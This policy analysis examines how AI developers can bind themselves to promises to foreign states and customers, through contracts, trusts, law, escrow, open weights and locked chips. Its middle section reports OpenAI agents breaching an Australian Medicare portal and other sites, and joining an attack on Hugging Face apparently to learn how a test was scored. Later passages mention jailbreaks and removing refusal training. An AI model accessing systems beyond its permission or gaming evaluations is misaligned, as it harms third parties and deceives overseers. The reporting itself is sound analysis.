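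Competitors may react to disclosure by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

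A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

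| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Publishing capabilities therefore tends to make the race more dangerous when enmity between the teams is high, but it makes the race safer when there is less enmity and the maximum capability is low.

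Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach. Their model doesn't include such agreements, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of openness.

The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues revised it to include luck, adding a setting called *decisiveness* that determines how much a lead raises a team's chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% when it is 6.

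When the model includes luck, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is high, above 6 in an example with an enmity of 0.9. Below that level, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk, and a team that learns it is far behind may compete less.

The paper illustrates this with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, showing the United States, a close rival, that it was behind. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he then raised it, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons provoked no such race. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

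Nobody knows how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology becomes better understood. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing major findings on nuclear fission in 1939, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, much of the uncertainty had gone and the race had begun. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing the same kind of information could calm competitors early on and alarm them later.

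Both models deal only with information about capability, so neither implies a reason for a developer to withhold how it contains its agents. The developer can publish that without revealing how strong it expects its next AI system to be.

### Secrets that help rivals

Katzke and Futerman describe a *transparency-security tradeoff*, an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Arms control needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. Monitoring can endanger a state because real inspections reveal more than whether it is complying, such as which weapons it does have.

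To convince a foreign government that it never trained a model to attack power stations, a developer may have to open its training records. A competitor could also learn from those records how to build the model. Suppose the government needs to see 60% of the records before it is convinced, but the developer would lose its lead if it showed more than 40%. Then no inspection of those records can satisfy both sides, even if the developer is telling the truth.

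The size of the problem depends on the technology. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two features that make it worse. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine more to tell them apart. If it is widespread in the economy and the armed forces, inspectors are more likely to see something sensitive. AI has both features, so Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

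They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would probably look different from most civilian AI work, and a state could keep the computers that train it separate from those its military uses. But a frontier developer's best model may be both a commercial product and a hacking tool, which makes it more like AI in general, where civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart.

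Developers can also exaggerate the need for secrecy. Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point for security against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security when they withheld other information. The two studies cover different companies and apply different standards, but Wan and colleagues say their project prompted some of the new disclosures. They believe companies can provide this level of detail with little or no loss of security. When a developer refuses to answer a question on security grounds, an outsider can reasonably ask who could misuse the answer, and how.

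### Harm without a remedy

An outsider may learn exactly what a developer did and still be unable to do anything about it. Disclosure meets only the first of three conditions in the definition of accountability that Rost uses: someone must be able to observe the conduct, require an explanation before a competent body, and impose consequences.

Rost judges that medical devices in the United States meet all three. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reported harms. Its advisory committees debate the evidence, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. If a developer's agent enters a foreign government's computers, that government may have no comparable process. Australia had to start working one out in September 2026.

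### Medicare and Hugging Face

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
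|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

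OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing billions of test and training runs, so any assurance it gave in July that its agents had not touched Australian systems would have been sincere but wrong. Its decision to wait 29 days after finding the breach before giving notice is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and said it should have given notice even with partial information.

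The government caused some of the delay too. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They then took days to verify it and pass it on. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to how OpenAI gave notice as well as when.

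The disclosure was still valuable. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without it. The agency closed the portal, searched its logs and began fixing the software. The minister responsible asked for the data to move to a better-protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's word, since it had its own logs and knew the portal held only statistics.

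Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. A taskforce had to consider whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law suited AI agents. The full extent of the problem also took time to emerge. In September, ministers mentioned three other government websites, where the agent's activity appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public, including the Medicare files.

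The July attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to look for other misbehaviour by its agents, and this search uncovered the Medicare breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, as did METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how a test was scored.

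The reports on Hugging Face established who was responsible and made a deliberate attack by OpenAI look unlikely. Outside investigators had seen some of the evidence, so readers didn't have to rely only on the company's word, although OpenAI had redacted parts. But publishing the reports didn't compensate Hugging Face or reveal which other organisations the agents had reached. On the day they were published, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, but Australia had not yet heard of it. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more.

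A government that wants prompt reports of breaches has to be careful about how it punishes developers that report them. Suppose a victim has only a 10% chance of discovering a breach without the developer's help, and a developer that reports one faces a penalty of 20. If the penalty for a concealed breach that is later discovered is also 20, the developer expects to lose 20 by reporting and only 2 by concealing. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed 200 before the developer expected to lose less by reporting.

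Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told an inquiry that they would welcome it. Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days. In September, a government official said OpenAI's timetable was to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Under this timetable, OpenAI decides which incidents are ready. A law could instead count the deadline from when the company first has good reason to suspect a breach, and name the office that must receive the report.

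## How a developer can give up the power to break its word

Australia eventually learned what OpenAI's agent had done in the Medicare portal, but this gave it no control over what OpenAI's agents would do next. To give outsiders that control, a developer has to accept a binding device, meaning a legal, organisational or technical arrangement that it cannot undo alone. Contracts are the most familiar kind, and chips designed to enforce a rule are among the most speculative. For any such device, an outsider should ask who can release the developer from its promise and how independent they are of the developer.

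### Contracts

A contract binds a developer because a court can make it pay for breaking its word or, less often, order it to do what it promised. AI developers already sign contracts that they can't easily leave. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the documents for the company's stock market listing, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. About $250 billion of this goes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Few of an AI developer's customers have as much bargaining power as these cloud providers, though several ministries buying together might get better terms than one buying alone.

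Courts usually base damages on what the customer lost, not on what the developer gained. In the earlier example, a firm that builds on a developer's model gains 2 if supply continues and loses 1 if it stops, so the damages would be 3. The developer earns 2 by keeping its promise. If it would earn 3 by cutting the firm off, it would have nothing left after paying damages, so it keeps supplying. If the gain from a cutoff grows to 30, it would still have 27 after paying. The two sides can't fix this with an enormous penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. Contracts can therefore deter a developer from breaking its word for ordinary commercial gain, but they don't solve the power shift problem.

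Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a ministry that pays $2 million a year and needs $15 million to move its records elsewhere would recover only $2 million. It should negotiate the limit before any other term on damages. A ministry that distrusts American courts can ask for arbitration in a neutral country. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions, so the ministry could pursue the developer's assets in any of them.

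The main drawback for the developer is having to reserve computing capacity it might prefer to use elsewhere. Anthropic cited a shortage of capacity when it cut off Windsurf, and a contract with guaranteed capacity would have prevented it from solving the shortage that way. Contracts suit dependent states and customer firms best, and offer little to a rival state because no award of damages would compensate it for a successful attack.

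### Trusts and charters

A contract doesn't control who runs the company, so it only partly addresses the type shift problem. Some developers have given people other than their investors a say in choosing the board.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue a public mission, and the interests of people the company affects, alongside profit. This matters most when somebody offers to buy the company, because the directors can consider more than the price. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter as a contrasting example. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders.

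Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds one special share, which it can't sell and which pays nothing but lets it elect directors. Anthropic describes these directors as a majority of the board, four of the seven, but according to La Nación the trust freely chooses only three. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

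Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a profitable but dangerous model, and the founders disagree. If every director votes the way the people who chose them want, the board splits three to three, and the seventh director decides. The founders can block any candidate for that seat who seems likely to side with the trust. But directors can vote as they please once elected, so the trust may still win. The trust can't make everyday decisions or, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, dismiss the chief executive directly.

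Other people can also override the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, before the listing a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The listed company has separate conditions for amending the trust's share.

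The founders' control of Anthropic can end. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back their special share without payment. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used to slow hostile takeovers. The trust should gain influence at that point. This offers some reassurance to outsiders worried about who will run Anthropic in fifteen years, but for now the founders have the largest say.

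Foreign governments and customers have almost no way to enforce any of this. Under the terms before the listing, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. The listing on 19 November 2026 gave outsiders one limited way to sue. Delaware lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue over its duty to balance profit with its mission if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many ministries could afford that. But a court would defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest. A ministry would also be suing as a shareholder, so even if it won, the court would not be enforcing any promise to supply it.

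Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trustees. But at the time of the reorganisation, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions for the reorganisation and can act if OpenAI violates them, but a foreign customer can only ask them to do so.

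These structures make a sudden change of aims less likely, but they slow decisions and weaken investors' rights. They also don't protect any particular promise. Anthropic's trust had existed for more than two years when the company dropped its pledge to pause. A charter could do more if it listed specific promises that the company can't change without the trustees' consent, and gave the people those promises protect a right to sue.

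### Submission to law

A developer can also operate where the law already requires what it has promised. It then can't release itself from the promise by amending its own policy, although it can lobby to change the law or leave the market.

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest example. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. On that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion. Because the maximum rises with revenue, it remains a stronger deterrent than a fixed sum as a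 developer grows. But it won't deter a developer that would gain more than the maximum fine by breaking the rules and can tolerate any further restrictions.

When the Commission raises a concern about a severe risk from one of the most capable models, the Act also lets the developer offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The developer could then be fined for breaking a promise about safeguards that it made voluntarily. A firm that builds products on a model can file a complaint if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

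The Act mainly protects people in Europe from dangerous models. It doesn't require a developer to keep supplying anyone, and the Commission's power to restrict a model could interrupt a customer's service. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, the ones a rival state fears most.

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A developer can't end these audits by declining to renew a contract, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with their evaluators. But the state legislature could repeal the requirement, and Congress could override it. An audit also shows only whether a developer is following its rules. It would help a foreign customer only if the results were public and covered something the customer cared about.

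Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, would certify that a developer meets a high standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This might persuade more developers to accept oversight, but it would also limit bystanders' ability to sue. For example, a foreign firm could lose its claim against the developer if a customer used the model to attack the firm's systems.

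Ball argues for regulating companies rather than individual models, and this argument is useful for any device that binds a developer to its promises. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule that names one model may soon cover nothing important. A promise should therefore bind the company and whatever it runs, unless the customer needs one specific version.

### Publishing the weights

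A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, gives a state that depends on the model a near guarantee against being cut off, because the developer can't take back a copy the state has downloaded. The state should install its copy on its own computers and test that it works without any connection to the developer.

The guarantee is not quite complete. The state needs enough computers and skilled staff to run the model, and should check that the licence doesn't let the developer withdraw permission later. The developer might still stop fixing security flaws. The guarantee also doesn't cover later models. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but this gave nobody a right to the weights of GPT-6. A three-year-old model may be good enough for a hospital that only uses it to summarise patient notes, but it would not be for a cybersecurity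 agency facing attackers with newer models.

Publishing the weights costs the developer sales, because other companies can offer the same model. The developer also loses control over misuse. Ball notes that developers often can't monitor how people use an open model, and that someone with the weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change. If it does, a developer can't take back weights it has already published.

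Publishing a model's weights reassures states that depend on the model, but it may harm bystanders, and anyone could use the model against a rival state. A narrower option is to install the weights only in one customer's data centre, under a contract that forbids copying. This protects the customer against a cutoff almost as well, but a thief or a disloyal employee could still publish the weights.

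### Escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier goes out of business. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier stops maintaining the product.

An AI developer could deposit a model's weights in the same way, with the code and instructions needed to run them. If the developer cut off a health ministry without good reason, the agent would give the ministry the deposit. The developer gives up less this way than by publishing the weights, because it keeps control of the model as long as it keeps its promise. The ministry should insist that the developer deposit each new version within, say, 30 days, and that someone regularly test whether the deposit runs. The ministry also needs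 computers ready, since a hospital can't wait a year for a new data centre. Somebody other than the developer has to decide whether the cutoff was justified.

Escrow can also work as a penalty, where the developer deposits money or other assets and loses them if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its adversaries this way, and identify three difficulties, all of which apply in some form to a company.

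The first question is when to return the deposit. If the developer gets it back after five years, it can break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the owner can keep using indefinitely, such as AI chips. The United States could place many of its chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit long after the owner reaches some level of AI capability, which would at least give adversaries time to catch up or negotiate.

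A developer could also place chips abroad, but it would have to trust the host. A host government that needed computing power might seize the chips and invent a breach to justify the seizure. The developer could reduce this danger by spreading the chips across several countries or requiring a panel to approve any seizure, though a panel can't physically stop a government.

The second difficulty is setting a deposit large enough to deter a breach but small enough to be politically acceptable. To deal with the power shift problem, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

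A company can also deposit its own shares. If a company worth $1.5 trillion deposits 1% of its stock, the deposit is worth $15 billion, and it grows in proportion to the company's value. According to La Nación, Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. This suggests that investors will tolerate setting aside that much, although the pledge is not a penalty for breaking promises. But existing shareholders bear the loss if the company breaks its promise, and the managers who decide to break it may own only a small part of the company. A deposit that includes the managers' own shares would deter them more.

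The third difficulty is that the owner might take the deposit back by force. A state about to attack its rival might seize the chips with the same new weapons. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once. A developer has no army, but it may have AI systems that are very good at hacking, and it might use them to disable its chips remotely or to wipe deposited weights before the agent could release them. An agent holding weights should therefore keep at least one copy offline.

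### Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification

A model specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these specifications, so that a model would refuse to help overthrow a government or disable another country's defences. The idea resembles proposals for AI that obeys treaties such as the UN Charter.

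A developer could train its model to refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. If this worked, a rival state would benefit most, because the refusal would protect it even from a developer or operator that wanted to attack. The developer would lose some military and intelligence customers, and it would have to define sovereignty precisely enough for training. A model that refuses to look for weaknesses in a power grid protects a foreign country from attack, but that country can't then use the model to protect its own grid.

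The developer could still change the rule by rewriting the specification, or train a second version of the model without the rule. Patell and Guest propose a public process for changing a specification, with audits whenever someone removes a guarantee and strict limits on who may use the altered model. Their proposals are for the US government, but a developer could adopt them too. They would make it harder to reverse the rule quietly, provided that someone outside the company could check that staff were following the process.

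Outsiders can't easily confirm that the rule works. The specification shows only what the developer intended, and training sometimes fails to produce that behaviour. Testing helps, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a model refuses all 1,000 of an evaluator's independent requests for help with an attack, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 similar requests might succeed about 30 times. A determined attacker would also look for wording that the evaluator hadn't tried, so the real risk could be higher.

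The tested model may also differ from the ones the developer and its home government use. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. A rival state would therefore have to keep verifying every copy that the developer and its home government use. Until that is possible, a clause about sovereignty only states the developer's intent. The clause may still be worth having, since employees and the public can point to it if the developer removes it.

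### Chips that enforce a rule

Hardware might eventually make such a rule much harder to evade. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This *guarantee processor* could sign statements about what the chip has done, such as that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase the secret key it signs with, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

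The processor could also block forbidden computations. In what Petrie and colleagues call a *binding commitment*, the owner chooses a rule and locks its chips to it for a fixed term. The owner can't remove the rule during that term, and outsiders can verify the lock is in place. For example, a developer could lock 100,000 chips for two years to a rule against training any model above a certain size. A rival state wouldn't have to rely on the developer's continuing goodwill, as long as the hardware was secure and the developer had no other chips to use instead.

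The same hardware could let a developer guarantee access without publishing the weights. The developer could send an encrypted model to chips that a dependent state controls. The state could then use the model privately, and the developer could not revoke its access. The chips would prevent the state from copying the model or removing its safeguards. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between protecting a customer from a cutoff and protecting bystanders from misuse. The developer still could not stop misuse that the safeguards missed.

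The chips can't enforce every promise. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't detect whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses intends to repair them or exploit them. A promise not to attack anyone would have to become a rule about something the chip can measure, such as how much computing power went into training a model or which safeguards are active. Whoever can change the chip's basic software may also be able to remove the rule, so it gives outsiders no assurance if the developer alone has that power. Requiring several governments to approve each change makes the rule much stronger, but it also gives those governments power over the developer's business.

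Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it could take several years to reach a very high standard of physical security and to develop sophisticated ways to verify what chips do. Certain chips could already encrypt data while processing it and prove which software they were running, though not yet for work spread across many chips. Researchers had also built a prototype for testing a model without showing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules would create demand for more secure chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind those rules. A developer that needs to reassure someone in 2027 should not plan on having this technology.

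Patell and Guest describe a related idea called automatic degradation, in which breaking a promise automatically locks or destroys the promiser's own assets. A switch might cut power to military data centres if sensors detected that the centres' owner had launched a first strike. The penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's courage to impose it, but an enemy might fake the evidence and trigger the switch when the owner had done nothing wrong.

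The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar legal mechanism. Any party other than Iran could start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used the process in 2025, and Russia and China rejected the result. A penalty that takes effect automatically in law may still need unwilling people to carry it out, which is part of the appeal of building it into hardware.

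### How long to lock a rule

| Device | Who can undo it | Main cost to the developer | Whom it reassures most | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both sides together, or the developer if it pays damages | Reserved capacity | Dependent states and customer firms | In use |
| Trust or charter | Founders, employees, shareholders or trustees, depending on the terms | Slower decisions and weaker investor rights | Outsiders who fear a new owner | In use |
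| Submission to law | Legislators, or the developer if it leaves the market | Fines and the work of complying | People and firms the law protects | EU powers in force, Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Published weights | Nobody, once others have copies | Lost sales and no control over misuse | Dependent states with their own computers | In use |
| Weights in escrow | The agent, on agreed conditions | Risk of theft | Dependent states and customer firms | Established for ordinary software |
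| Chips held abroad | The host government | Risk of wrongful seizure | Rival states | Proposal |
| Sovereignty in a specification | The developer | Lost military customers | Rival states, but only weakly | Possible now, hard to verify |
| Locked chips | Whoever can change their software | Loss of flexibility | Rival states | Probably years away |

The harder a commitment device is to undo, the more damage it does if its rule goes out of date, as Anthropic's early biology tests did. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from additional training after the main training run. Ball notes that many regulatory thresholds written before these models arrived would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. If developers had locked their chips to such a threshold for ten years, the chips would have kept allowing dangerous models and might have blocked large but harmless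 ones.

Suppose a rule has a 10% chance each year of becoming harmful or useless. The chance that this happens rises to 41% over five years and 65% over ten. A one-year lock limits the damage but protects outsiders for only a year.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners promise to renew their commitments some time before the old ones end. For example, a developer could lock its chips for two years and renew the lock every year. If it ever failed to renew, outsiders would still have a year to prepare. The developer would never be more than two years from escaping a bad rule. A rival state that needs five years to build a defence would want a six-year lock, also renewed every year, and the developer would have to accept a greater risk of being stuck with a bad rule.

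An emergency exit would reduce that risk, but the developer might use it to break its word. Requiring consent from the outsider whom the rule protects would prevent this. That requirement would work well if the rule harmed both sides, but a rival state might refuse to lift a rule that harmed only the developer. A neutral panel could hold the deciding vote, provided the rival trusted it not to release the developer too easily.

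Some promises are safer to make irrevocable than others. A promise that a ministry may keep using a model it already has is narrow, and unlikely to become dangerous if the model is weak, so it may be reasonable for the developer to bind itself for ten years. A promise about how to train every future model depends on guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, so a developer should be much more reluctant to make it irrevocable.

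## When the developer's own government can overrule the promise

A developer that has bound itself to supply a foreign ministry for ten years may still have to stop at once if its home government orders it to. Penalties on the developer can't remove that risk, so beyond a certain point the developer helps the ministry more by limiting the damage an order would do.

A home government has four main ways to overrule a developer.

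| Power | What the government can do with it | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stop the developer from serving foreigners | The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Compelled disclosure | Obtain a customer's data from the developer, even if the data is abroad | The CLOUD Act, 2018 |
| Procurement pressure | Punish a developer that limits how the government may use its models | The Defense Department's action against Anthropic, 2026 |
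| Control over recipients | Decide which customers get a restricted model | Approval of partner lists, July 2026 |

### The June 2026 shutoff

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

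The order came three days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

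The letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons. The administration said it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

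If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the shutoff denied them. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and a government that hears of a gap in the safeguards on a very capable hacking model may not have time to measure it before acting. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law.

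Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 was still limited to a set of US organisations |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 |

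Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to let government partners test its most capable new models before release and to warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also offered them significant computing power and teams of its staff to work on "shared government priorities".

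These terms affect outsiders differently. A hospital in Lyon regained access to Fable 5, and earlier government testing may make another sudden order less likely. A rival state saw an American developer respond to pressure by making more of its staff and computers available to the US government.

Some restrictions on the strongest models remained or grew. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding who could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, noted that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the government's unpublished framework for frontier models stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

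Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although similar American organisations did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to a decision by Anthropic and reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. But the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so not all American developers had stopped sharing. A foreign government in this position can't easily tell whether the developer or Washington is denying it access, and therefore which to hold responsible.

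### Europe asks for a guarantee

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days because of the order, according to Chatham House. Britain spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance".

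The G7 summit opened in Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched off access like a light, according to Newsday (2026). His commercial argument is serious because a foreign customer who expects interruptions will pay less for a model. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, but Europe also had to catch up.

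Leaders at the summit discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners might be countries or companies, and that several delegates raised the idea with Lutnick (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) gives the argument for the scheme, which is that members could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

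If the partners were companies, a French bank might have access while the French cybersecurity agency did not. If Washington could remove a partner at will, a dependent state could use the models today but would have no assurance of access next year. Even a trusted partner would probably get access later than the US government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that an executive order of 2 June provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other partner, with a classified threshold determining which models qualify.

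European officials sought a broader assurance in the talks on Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure AI supply chains among friendly countries. The United States wanted European help in reducing its dependence on Chinese minerals, and the EU wanted continued access to American chips and models. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made that access his main request when he went to Washington to sign. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that he returned without even an informal guarantee. The European Commission announced the signing on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while both Anthropic models were still unavailable in Europe.

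The EU did get one informal assurance that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips, which could have affected the Dutch equipment maker ASML. After hearing this, France dropped its objections to joining. But Washington was not willing to limit what it might withhold from Europe.

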